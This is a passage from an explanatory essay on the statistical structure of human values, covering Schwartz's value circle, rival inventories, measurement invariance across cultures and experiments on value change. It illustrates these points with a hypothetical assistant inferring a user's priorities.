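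$$r' = \frac{r-m}{1-m}$$

where *m* is the average of the whole correlation table, including the correlation of 1 that each value has with itself. For the European data, *m* is (1 + 9 × .27)/10, or .34. Two values with no correlation in the raw ratings would end up at −.52. The lowest raw correlation, −.04, would become −.58, and the highest, .57, would become .35. Real values don't meet the two conditions exactly, but the calculation shows how much opposition centering can create.

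Whether that opposition between values is real depends on why some people rate every value highly. They may tend to use the top of the scale, or they may be more guided by values in general. In the second case, centering makes people who hold all the values strongly look as if they favor some at the expense of others.

Borg and Bardi report evidence for and against centering. They cite a personality study in support, in which the raw answers of people with little formal education didn't show the expected five traits but the corrected answers showed them clearly. They also find that a person's average value rating, which centering removes, predicts well-being. In the European data, it correlates at .22 with having a sense of direction in life, .21 with optimism and .24 with feeling positive about oneself. The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction falls from .23 to .11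 after centering. But a habit of agreeing with most statements could explain part of these results, because people with that habit would also agree with "I am always optimistic about my future".

Centering also has a mixed effect on the maps. The table gives the stress for all six datasets, first with the values placed freely and then with the values restricted to a perfect circle.

| Sample | Average raw correlation | Free map, raw | Free map, centered | Perfect circle, raw | Perfect circle, centered |
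|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | .39 | .078 | .128 | .195 | .155 |
| British university students | .24 | .074 | .086 | .165 | .106 |
| British residents | .24 | .053 | .059 | .082 | .070 |
| American adults | .20 | .039 | .046 | .076 | .059 |
| Iranian students | .16 | .096 | .139 | .229 | .153 |
| Residents of 29 European countries | .27 | .038 | .039 | .101 | .045 |

Borg and Bardi report in their abstract that centering gives more circular maps with lower stress, meaning a better fit. The fit does improve when the values are forced onto a perfect circle, but maps without that constraint fit the raw ratings slightly better in every sample. Centering therefore makes the values look more like a perfect circle without improving the fit of the unconstrained maps. The ten values appear in roughly the same places with or without centering.

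People's overall rating level matters more in unfolding. The raw ratings from the 69 British students required a third dimension, and a two-dimensional map of them showed no circle. In three dimensions, the values formed a circle that lay almost entirely in one plane, and people's distance from that plane correlated at −.84 with their average rating. The extra dimension therefore mostly recorded how high people rated everything, and researchers can keep it in the model instead of discarding it.

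Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, tested whether centering improves accuracy by using simulated data, where the true value scores are known. Centering recovered these scores more accurately when a common factor influenced all the answers, unless the true values were consistently and positively correlated. In a real survey nobody knows which situation applies, and Rudnev concludes that both centering and not centering can cause bias.

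Whether an assistant should use raw or centered scores depends on what it needs to know. To choose between a familiar hotel and a new one for Marta, it needs her relative priorities, which centered scores provide. But it shouldn't conclude from a low centered score for stimulation that she dislikes novelty, because her raw rating might be as high as anyone's.

### One circle or several separate dimensions

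The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people to rank goals and placed each person on a single scale from material to "post-material" values. Ranking makes opposition inevitable, because moving one goal up moves another down. The German sociologist Helmut Klages and his colleagues used ratings instead, and factor analysis gave them two independent factors. One combined duty, acceptance and security, and the other combined self-actualization and social engagement. People could score high on both, and those who did, whom Klages called "active realists", were often the most common type. Later versions of the model have three factors: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism.

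In Schwartz's circular model, Marta's attachment to tradition is evidence that openness matters less to her. But if Klages is right that the factors are nearly independent, we can infer almost nothing from it about how creative or politically engaged she wants to be.

Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle ...?*, compared Schwartz's and Klages's models using answers from 3,272 residents of Mannheim. Each person responded to the 21 portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire and to a second list of values that grew out of Klages's work. When the researchers extracted three factors from the portrait responses, they got Klages's three, and the highest correlation between them was only .17. But the standard tests for the number of factors indicated four or five, and the four-factor solution matched Schwartz's four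 groups.

Responses to both questionnaires also formed Schwartz's circle. The map of his ten values had a stress (misfit) of .029. A joint map of 22 values from both lists had a stress of .09, and its points lay almost perfectly in a circle. Klages's three factors appeared on the map as three sectors. Borg and colleagues conclude that the circle is the better model for both questionnaires because it predicts the order of the values and has room for new ones, whereas Klages's model needs another factor for each new value.

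Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Factor analysis looks for directions along which answers vary, and three directions can look separate even if the values between them form a continuous ring. Klages also worked with raw ratings, in which a person can score high on everything, as active realists do. The other model subtracts each person's average rating, so the same person scores about average on everything.

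The Mannheim data support the circle as a description of how values are ordered, but they give less support to the idea that two axes are enough. Religion formed its own factor in every analysis of the second list and was by far the worst fit on the joint map, though it landed near tradition and conformity, as expected. The position of security depended on the questions. It was near power when measured with Schwartz's portraits, which cover safe surroundings and social order, and closer to benevolence when measured with the second list, which covers health and security in general. One respondent valued conformity according to one questionnaire but not the other.

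### Other inventories

Schwartz claims that his list of ten values is close to complete. He says that virtually all the items in earlier lists from different cultures fit one of the ten, with a possible eleventh, spirituality, for goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. Cieciuch points out that rival models of values particularly challenge this claim. Rival models also help check the number of dimensions, because a researcher who writes questions to fit a theory has some influence over how many dimensions the study finds.

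Some inventories avoid this by starting with the words for values in a language's dictionary. People rate the words, and researchers use factor analysis to group them. The Estonian Value Survey has six factors and the Austrian Value Questionnaire has five, one of which is religiosity. Borg and colleagues report that inventories of this kind produce statistical structures comparable to Schwartz's, though by design they include more values specific to one culture. So the structure seems to be similar when researchers start from ordinary vocabulary, but describing it takes more than two factors.

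Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, covers only the concerns behind moral judgments. Its original questionnaire measures five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six. Judging by the definitions, care and equality overlap with benevolence and universalism, while loyalty, authority and purity overlap with the conservation values. Stimulation and hedonism have no counterpart, which is expected because people rarely treat them as moral values. A model trained only on moral judgments would therefore learn little about half of the values in Schwartz's circle.

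Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel place countries on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. The two axes explain more than 70% of the differences between countries on ten survey questions. The first axis resembles the contrast between conservation and openness, with a strong emphasis on religion. The second combines economic security, trust and tolerance, and has no single equivalent on Schwartz's circle.

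However, that 70% is for national averages. Averaging the answers of a thousand people cancels out most of their individual differences, so two numbers can describe a country much better than they describe a person like Marta. The figure is therefore not evidence that individuals' values have two dimensions.

### What the two axes leave out

Using European Social Survey data, Borg and Bardi correlate each centered value with how religious people say they are, and the correlations follow the order of the values around the circle. The correlation is highest for tradition (.30) and falls through conformity (.12), security (.11), and power and achievement (both −.04) to hedonism (−.18), on the far side of the circle. It then rises through stimulation (−.14), self-direction (−.13) and universalism (.01) to benevolence (.02).

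If only the two axes mattered and the values were evenly spaced, these correlations would follow a smooth wave. The best-fitting wave accounts for about 82% of the variation among the ten correlations, but it puts tradition at .17 when the actual figure is .30. The two axes alone therefore capture the general pattern but badly underestimate the correlation for tradition, the value that matters most for religion.

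The correlations between the 19 narrower values give a more general estimate. Schwartz and colleagues calculated all 171, using a model that allows for measurement error and for people's tendency to rate everything high. In the samples with a six-point scale, the correlations averaged .18, with a standard deviation of .23. The average squared correlation is therefore .18² + .23², or about .085. Knowing one value exactly would, on average, account for 8.5% of the variance in another and reduce the typical error in predicting it by about 4%. Values close together on the map predict each other better. Humility and the wish to avoid upsetting people, which shared a region, correlate at .58, but this still leaves two-thirds of the variance in each unexplained by the other.

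The same two numbers limit how much any two dimensions can capture. The eigenvalues of a table of 19 values add up to 19, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table, which is 19 + 342 × .085, or about 48. If the two largest eigenvalues add up to *S*, then

$$\frac{S^2}{2} + \frac{(19-S)^2}{17} \le 48$$

This means that *S* can't be much more than 9.2, or 49% of the total. In the samples with an eleven-point scale, the limit is 53%. Some of that share belongs to individual values and only happens to lie along the two dimensions, as in the earlier example with ten values. In the best case for the six-point samples, with the shared part spread evenly, about 57% of the variance in each narrow value would lie outside the two dimensions, and the actual share may be larger. These figures already allow for measurement error, so better questionnaires wouldn't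 reduce the share outside the two dimensions much.

Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values in a Third-Order Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, tested whether the 19 values combine into the original ten and then into the four groups. They used the answers of 3,261 people from the 2012 study. After they added two links that the original model lacked, the model scored .884 on the fit index, below the threshold of .90, but passed on another measure of fit. They accepted this fit as reasonable because complicated models tend to score lower. The strongest opposition they found, between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, was only a small negative correlation. So the groups seem real, but caring a lot about other people is weak evidence that someone doesn't care about success.

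The variance outside the axes matters partly because narrow values that sit side by side often relate very differently to the same outcome. A desire for wealth and a desire to control people both count as power, but in the 2012 data the first correlates at .43 with wanting a job with a high income and the second at .13. Schwartz and colleagues also describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, which found that people who valued the security of society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety made no difference.

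A broad score can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the Italian sample, older people cared more about nature (a correlation of .26) and about equality and justice (.17), but less about tolerance (−.13). In an earlier Italian sample with similar demographics, universalism as a whole correlated with age at only .09.

Schwartz and colleagues directly compared how well the original ten values and the more detailed set of 19 predict people's beliefs. The ten values explained 14.3% of the variance in whether people think it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the 19 explained 16.5%. For whether homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%. The gain of about two percentage points is modest, but it would probably have been larger if the 19 values had been compared with two axes instead of ten values.

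Beliefs are also different from behavior, and the closest thing to behavior in the 2012 study is how often people say they pray. Tradition correlates with prayer at .45, and following rules, its neighbor in the conservation group, correlates at .13. If those two values aren't negatively correlated with each other, an equal average of them can't correlate with prayer at more than .41, so adding rule-following makes the prediction worse than using tradition alone. This example favors narrow values more than most would, because the definition of tradition includes religion. But it shows how an assistant could go wrong with Marta. If it knew only that she was high on conservation, it would make the same guess about how often she prays as it would for a colleague who never prays but always follows the rules.

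## Whether the structure is the same across groups

Suppose a company develops an assistant with German users and then offers it in the Philippines. For its guesses to stay accurate, people's answers have to reflect their values in the same way in both countries, and those values have to correlate in the same way. Psychologists have mostly tested the first condition. Fewer studies have measured the second, which transfer from one value to another also depends on.

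### How an answer depends on a value

The standard tests treat a person's answer to a questionnaire item as a sum:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{value} + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the average answer of people whose value is zero. The loading is how far the answer rises when the value rises by one point, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the equation is the same in every group. Researchers test this in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

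- configural invariance: the same items reflect the same values in every group
- metric invariance: the loadings are also equal
- scalar invariance: the intercepts are also equal

Suppose people in Marta's village and people in the capital care equally about tradition, averaging 4 on the underlying scale. The tradition portrait has a loading of 0.8 in both places. It mentions religious and family customs, and everyone in the village attends the saint's day, devout or not, so villagers say the portrait is more like them than people in the capital with the same values do. If the intercept is 1.2 in the village and 0.6 in the capital, the average answer is 1.2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 in the village and 0.6 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 in the capital. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that villagers care more about tradition.

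Adding 0.6 to everyone's answer in the village wouldn't change the correlations there, because each person would stay the same distance from the village average. Unequal loadings, however, can make an assistant misjudge how much people's values differ. If the loading were 0.8 in the village but 0.4 in the capital, two people in the capital whose values differ by one point would differ by only 0.4 in their answers. An assistant that used the village's loading would infer that their values differ by half a point.

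Scalar tests can also miss a bias. If villagers habitually agree more with every tradition item by the same amount, this looks the same in the statistical model as a real difference in values. The intercepts will appear equal, and the village will appear more traditional.

Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that metric invariance lets researchers compare how strongly values relate to each other, or to other variables, in different groups. To compare groups' average values, researchers also need scalar invariance.

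A questionnaire that passes all three steps lets us compare the relationships between values across countries, but those relationships may still differ. Tradition and conformity could correlate at .5 in one country and at 0 in another. Marta's attachment to tradition would then be useful evidence about her conformity in the first country and no evidence in the second.

### What the invariance tests find

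Davidov, in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, tested the European Social Survey's 21 portraits in 25 countries. Cieciuch and colleagues report that researchers could separate only seven of the ten values in this and related analyses, and so had to merge some neighboring pairs. The seven values reached metric but not scalar invariance.

Invariance may fail partly because the questionnaire is short. Researchers often settle for partial invariance, which requires only two items per value to work the same way in every group. The questionnaire has just two items for most values, so both must meet this requirement. When Cieciuch and Davidov compared Poland and Germany using a 40-item version, every value except stimulation reached scalar invariance.

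*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the broadest test so far. It analyzed 53,472 people's answers to the 57-item questionnaire for the 19 narrower values, using 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Humility was measured least reliably, reaching the required internal consistency in only four groups.

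They then tested invariance separately for each of the four broad groups of values. The table shows a common fit index at each step. The index should be above .90 at the first step and fall by no more than about .01 at each later step.

| Values | Same items | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
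| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that self-transcendence, openness and conservation have metric invariance, though openness is borderline. Self-enhancement failed the first step of invariance testing on another measure of fit, but it passed that step and came close to metric invariance after they allowed for two pairs of similarly worded items. None of the four came near scalar invariance.

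Because each analysis covered only one group of values, none of them tested whether tradition relates to stimulation in the same way everywhere. For that, Schwartz and Cieciuch turned to maps of all 19 values. The map for the pooled data had every value in the predicted order. They then compared it with each cultural group's own map, one axis at a time, using an index of congruence:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

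Here *x* is the position of value *i* on an axis of the group's map, and *y* is its position on the pooled map. By convention, a result above .90 counts as a match. All 49 groups matched on the axis that separates personal from social concerns, and 40 matched on the other axis. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below .85 on the second axis, which counts as a clear mismatch.

This is good evidence that the order of the values is similar in most of the world, though most samples were convenience samples. It is weaker evidence that values predict each other equally well everywhere. If a country's map had the same layout but half the height, the index would still be 1, even though values at the top and bottom could be much less opposed.

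### A looser standard

Some statisticians think the usual invariance tests are too strict because they require loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across groups. Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed an approximate Bayesian test that allows small differences. Researchers assume in advance that the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero with a small variance, such as .01 or .05, and then check whether the data fit. With a variance of .01, about 95% of the differences are smaller than 0.2 in either direction. With a variance of .05, about 95% are smaller than 0.44.

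Simulations suggest that differences of this size don't distort the conclusions of comparative studies. One reason is that random differences partly cancel out when items are averaged. If the intercepts of three items typically differ by 0.1 between groups, their average typically differs by only about 0.06.

Cieciuch and colleagues applied both tests to 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Ten of the 19 values passed the exact scalar test, and all 19 passed the approximate one. They caution that researchers still need to work out how much variance the approximate test should allow. The eight countries are far more alike than the 49 groups in the later study.

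In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications on personality, values and beliefs and found no questionnaire with full scalar invariance across cultures. The 21 portraits were among the better instruments, with partial scalar invariance. Sheppard and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about differences in average personality between cultures.

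### Where the circle flattens

Several studies have found that in some countries the value circle is closer to an ellipse or even a line. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) measured how flat it gets, using 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. The paper rotated the usual axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs from personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) to social focus (conservation and self-transcendence), and the other runs from growth (openness and self-transcendence) to protection (conservation and self-enhancement).

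The personal-social axis accounted for 10% to 29% of the variance in people's answers. The growth-protection axis accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. It accounted for less than 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Each of the 21 items contributes 4.8% of the variance, so in those samples the axis accounted for no more than about one item's share.

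Without that axis, openness merges with self-enhancement, and conservation merges with self-transcendence. If Marta lived in such a country, her attachment to tradition would suggest that she also cares a lot about other people's welfare. In Austria, it would be much weaker evidence of that.

The growth-protection axis was stronger in more developed countries, with a correlation of .76 within survey rounds. An earlier paper, *Structural Equivalence of the Values Domain Across Cultures* (Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, 2008), compared students and teachers in 38 countries using Schwartz's older questionnaire and found that his theory describes the average structure very well. But Strack and Dobewall report that the correlation between growth and protection values in those samples ranged from −.7 to −.2, and that the opposition was again stronger in more developed countries.

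Rating habits might explain part of the pattern. The tendency to give every item a similar rating accounted for 12% of the variance in Belgium in 2006 and 32% in Turkey in 2008. In the Turkish sample, that was almost three times as much as both value axes together. Samples where this tendency was stronger tended to have a weaker growth-protection axis (a correlation of −.71). A general habit of giving similar ratings should weaken both axes, but the tendency was almost unrelated to the strength of the personal-social axis.

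Strack and Dobewall conclude that only the conflict between personal and social concerns is universal. Schwartz and Cieciuch also found that groups in more developed societies matched the pooled map better on the growth-protection axis (a correlation of .48), but they consider the circle well supported. The disagreement is partly about what the theory claims. Schwartz predicts the order of the values around the circle, which a flattened circle can keep. How well an assistant can guess one value from another also depends on how flat the circle is.

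### Groups that don't follow borders

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, give reason to doubt that making one map per country would be enough if the structure differs between countries. They collected 318 correlation tables from 88 studies, with 251,239 respondents in 65 countries, sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations, and tested whether each cluster fit a circle.

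Three clusters fit well both statistically and in the order of the values. Two clearly failed. In both, openness and self-enhancement were on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other, as in Strack and Dobewall's flattest samples. In one of them, 79% of the tables came from Eastern Europe and nearly all came from the European Social Survey. The other was culturally mixed and included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa.

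Strack and Dobewall describe these as clusters of countries, but tables from one region often ended up in different clusters. Eastern European tables also made up about a quarter of a cluster that came closer to the predicted order. Steinmetz and colleagues conclude that culture, questionnaire, survey method and age together produce the differences. Such characteristics explained half the variation between studies in how tradition correlates with universalism, but only 11% of the variation in how conformity correlates with hedonism.

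Opposite values predicted each other at most weakly, even in the three clusters that fit the circle best, where the estimated correlations between opposite points were −.20, −.11 and .04. Rating habits may have hidden some of the opposition, as in the raw ratings discussed earlier. Steinmetz and colleagues also assumed measurement invariance without testing it, so some of the differences between clusters could come from how people understood the questions.

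### Whether values predict each other equally well everywhere

*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) is the most direct test of what transfer requires. It reports the correlations, based on centered scores, between the four broad groups of values in 376 samples. The samples included 466,047 people from 104 countries and used three types of questionnaire.

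| Pair | Average correlation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | −.73 | −.86 to −.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.56 | −.76 to −.26 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | −.41 | −.72 to .08 for these two pairs together |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | −.41 | −.72 to .08 for these two pairs together |
| Openness and self-enhancement | .09 | −.36 to .60 |
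| Conservation and self-transcendence | .08 | −.45 to .55 |

As with the ten values, centering produces much of the negative correlation. Centering four scores of equal spread forces their correlations to average −.33, and the six averages in the table have a mean of −.32. Without centering, almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposites. But the order of the pairs was similar either way, so centering alone doesn't explain the contrast between the top and bottom rows.

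These ranges make it possible to work out when a correlation from one country is useful in another. Suppose an assistant has learned that two values correlate at *b*, and uses this where the true correlation is *r*. If both values are in standard deviations from the local average, its average squared error is

$$1 - 2br + b^2$$

An assistant that ignores the known value and always guesses the average has an error of 1. Using the borrowed correlation lowers this error only if it has the same sign as the true correlation and is less than twice as strong.

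In every group, an assistant could predict a person's conservation from their openness better by using the worldwide average correlation of −.73 than by guessing the group's average. Its typical error would be .53 standard deviations where the true correlation is −.86, and .94 where it is −.45. For self-transcendence and self-enhancement, using the worldwide average of −.56 would be slightly worse than guessing the group's average in the most extreme sample, with a typical error of 1.01 standard deviations instead of 1.

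Applying one group's correlation between conservation and self-transcendence to another group is much riskier. An assistant that learned the correlation in a group where it is .55 and used it in one where it is −.45 would have a typical error of 1.34. It would infer from Marta's love of tradition that she is unusually concerned for others, although traditional people in her group put less weight on that concern than their neighbors do.

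Small samples or differences between questionnaires may partly explain the extremes. But the sign of the correlations also varied among the 29 countries in a single round of the European Social Survey, which uses one questionnaire and large national samples. Conservation and self-transcendence correlated positively in 20 of the 29 countries, and openness and self-enhancement did in 14. Rudnev's *Relations between values vary with economic development* gives the examples of France, where openness and self-enhancement correlate negatively, and Slovakia, where they correlate strongly and positively.

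Rudnev and colleagues argue that the values themselves relate to each other differently, because three questionnaires are unlikely to produce the same pattern of measurement errors. This seems plausible, though they didn't test invariance in all their samples. They relied on an earlier finding of partial metric invariance for two of the four groups of values in one round of the survey, and assumed it also holds elsewhere.

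National income explained up to 40% of the differences between countries in the correlations. In richer countries, neighboring groups of values were closer to independent. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people who have met their basic needs can pursue a wider range of goals, so their values fit a single dimension less well. They also cite a study that sorted Europeans into five types by value profile. Four types, covering about 80% of people, differed mainly in whether they put personal or social concerns first. The fifth gave high importance to both openness and self-transcendence, and was more common in rich countries and absent from some poorer ones. A national correlation therefore averages over types of people whose proportions differ between countries.

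These differences can also change what a value predicts about someone's opinions. An earlier study found that self-transcendence has a stronger effect on support for immigrants in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest this is because people in poorer countries who care more about others also tend to be less open to change. If openness makes people more welcoming to immigrants, their lower openness would partly offset the effect of self-transcendence.

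### Differences within one country

Groups within a country matter too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. All four broad groups of values reached scalar invariance between men and women. Between age groups, they reached only metric invariance, and self-enhancement was borderline even at that level.

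The two main oppositions appeared in the Chinese data, but some values were not where Schwartz's theory places them. In the theory, benevolence includes both being dependable and caring for people close to oneself. In the data, dependability lay between self-enhancement and conservation, opposite caring. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in China see trustworthiness both as necessary for success and as a social duty. Security also lay near universalism, perhaps because people see their own safety as part of everyone's.

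The position of dependability is uncertain because its items had low internal consistency (.55). But it had a similar position in the earlier Chinese data collected for the 49-group study. An assistant that treated dependability and caring as a single value could mistake an ambitious Chinese user's wish to be reliable for unusual warmth toward friends.

People aged 51 to 60 didn't match the overall Chinese map on either axis, with congruences of .78 and .48. Wang and colleagues mention that this generation grew up during the Cultural Revolution and the economic reforms. But the group had only 91 people with complete age and gender data, so chance could explain much of the mismatch. More than half of the participants with such data were under 18, so the overall map mostly describes adolescents.

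### Moral foundations

The structure of the Moral Foundations Theory questionnaires has replicated less well. Lecture notes on moral psychology by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describe a 2020 study by Iurino and Saucier, who collected new samples in 27 countries and couldn't reproduce the original questionnaire's five-factor structure. A later study in the United Kingdom didn't find it either. If the items don't group into the same foundations across populations, the questionnaire lacks even configural invariance.

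*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports a more favorable result. It used a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found the five foundations both in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and in others. But the loadings differed between the two groups, so the questionnaire had configural but not metric invariance. Comparing how strongly care relates to authority in each group could therefore be misleading, because a difference might come from the questionnaire items instead of from people's morals.

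### The case against strict tests

Some political scientists think invariance tests rule out too much. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) defend Welzel's index of "emancipative values", which combines support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. They argue that a measure is valid if it relates to other variables as theory predicts, even if its items don't correlate with one another. By their account, a set of items can have no common dimension among individuals and still be strongly related to other variables across countries.

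The sociologist Maksim Rudnev disagrees. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016), he recalls trying to test a related index of self-expression values across countries. The countries differed so much that his statistical models never reached a solution. Welzel replies in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) that researchers who insist on "internal coherence" discard measures with important and powerful links to what those measures should predict.

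In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) developed the argument further. The argument depends on whether a value causes people's answers or is made up of them. Household wealth, for example, is made up of a family's assets. One family may own a house and another may have savings, so the assets needn't be correlated for the total to be meaningful. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, explains that measures of this kind don't require strong correlations between items, so the usual tests of model quality don't apply to them.

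Meuleman, Zoltak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues don't give enough reason to think of values this way. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept some of the criticism of how researchers use invariance tests, but object that a measure can predict what it should and still be biased. For example, if one country's answers were all half a point too high, the measure could still predict voting within each country, but a comparison of national averages would be wrong.

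Even if Welzel and Inglehart are right about countries, their argument doesn't help an assistant with individual users. If a measure's items share no common dimension among individuals, the assistant has little basis for inferring Marta's answer to one item from her answer to another. Their emphasis on prediction is still useful, because a developer can check directly whether one value predicts another in a new country. With 400 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .05, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of .5 from zero easily.

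### What an assistant could carry to a new group

Each level of invariance would let an assistant reuse a different part of what it has learned:

| What is the same in both groups | What the assistant could reuse |
|---|---|
| Which items reflect which values (configural) | The list of values and the questions to ask about each |
| Loadings (metric) | The size of the difference in values to infer when two people in the same group answer differently |
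| Intercepts (scalar) | The scoring key for comparing people from different groups |
| Correlations between values | Its guesses about one value from another |

An assistant that learns from conversations has the same problem, because a remark, like a questionnaire item, can have a different intercept or loading in different groups. For example, quoting a proverb may indicate attachment to tradition in a group where few people do it, but not in one where everyone does.

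On the current evidence, an assistant that switches from German users to Filipino users could keep most of its list of values and the loadings for most of those values. It should compare each user with other people in the Philippines, because the intercepts probably differ. It could also keep the guess that people who give conservation high priority give openness low priority, since that held in every sample Rudnev and colleagues examined. But it would need data from the Philippines before using a Filipino user's respect for tradition to infer how much she cares about other people.

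## What a tradeoff between values is, and whether changing one changes others

People who prize security more than their neighbors tend to prize self-direction less. That is one kind of tradeoff, but the word can mean any of three things:

- a tradeoff between people: those who put more weight on security put less on self-direction
- a tradeoff over time: as security becomes more important to someone, self-direction becomes less important to her
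- a tradeoff in a choice: none of the available acts serves both security and self-direction

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of a choice that involves a tradeoff between values. An employee's boss asks her to do something she objects to. Complying serves security and conformity but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse.

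### How they come apart

Nadia, a hypothetical tenured historian, ranks security and self-direction above all her other values. Nobody can easily fire her and she picks her own research topics, so she rarely has to choose between the two. An assistant told only how much she values security would wrongly predict that she doesn't mind being told what to study. If her university made historians work on assigned topics or lose tenure, she would have to trade security against self-direction, even though she valued each as much as before.

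One act can sometimes serve opposing values on the circle. Saving money, for example, makes Nadia safer and also makes it easier for her to quit. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* gives the usual rule, that an act can serve neighboring values but not opposing ones, but this is too strong. How often two values clash depends on a person's options. People may also see a clash where there is none. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) notes that many ways of saving energy also save money, yet people may automatically see them as a sacrifice for humanity.

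A tradeoff between people can even exist alongside the opposite pattern over time. Here are three invented people, measured two years apart:

| | Security, first | Self-direction, first | Security, later | Self-direction, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chen | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The correlation between security and self-direction is −1 on both occasions. But Ana's two values rose together and Chen's fell together, so the changes correlate at +1. Researchers have to measure changes to find out whether there is a tradeoff over time, and they usually have to produce a change themselves to find out whether it causes another.

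### Raising a value on purpose

Maio and colleagues tried this with 175 students at Cardiff University, later excluding nine who had become suspicious. The students ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's broad groups. Most then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for Cardiff students, with one group's four values at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read a description of people who hold those four values, and wrote an explanation of why students would prefer them. A control group memorized terms from a passage about memory. Finally, everyone ranked 16 other values. Someone who had read that students prize being curious and independent, for example, now ranked values such as creativity and choosing one's own goals.

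The table shows how many places each group of values moved on average. A plus sign means that they became more important.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
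| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

The promoted group rose, the opposite group fell by a similar amount, and the other two groups didn't differ significantly from the control group. Because the students ranked the values, some had to fall when others rose, but that doesn't explain which ones fell. If the other three groups had offset the 2.4-place rise equally, each would have fallen by 0.8 places. The students weren't copying the invented ranking, since it put the opposite values no lower on average than the unrelated ones.

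The result could simply reflect students' beliefs about which values go together. Students who had just read about people concerned for the welfare of all human beings may have wanted to look like such people, and may have assumed that such people don't care about wealth. Maio and colleagues also measured the effect only within the same session. They note that earlier studies using this kind of feedback produced changes that lasted more than six months, but nobody knows whether the effects on other values last that long.

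A later experiment that used ratings instead of rankings had a different result. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 92 students to rate 20 values on a scale from −1 to 7. Half rated only how important each value was to them now, and the other half rated its importance in the past, present and future side by side. Thinking about the past and future raised the present importance of openness from 4.03 to 5.02. The average for conservation was also slightly higher (3.47 compared with 3.04). After centering, conservation was the same in both groups, and the values that lost relative importance were self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which should be unrelated to openness according to the circle.

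This experiment was small and wasn't meant to test the circle, but it suggests that raising one value doesn't have to lower its opposite when people can rate every value highly.

### From primed values to behavior

The other four experiments by Maio and colleagues used priming, which means exposing people to a concept in one task to see whether it affects what they do in the next. All the participants were Cardiff students. The researchers measured behavior, not how important the participants considered values, and they didn't prime any unrelated values.

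Two of the experiments concerned security and self-direction. In one, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words related to security, self-direction or clothing. They then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, with cleaning wipes nearby. Maio and colleagues treated cleanliness as a security behavior and scored how early each student asked for a new pen or used a wipe, from 1 (never) to 4 (during the first task). The average score was 3.21 after security words, 2.84 after clothing words and 2.30 after self-direction words.

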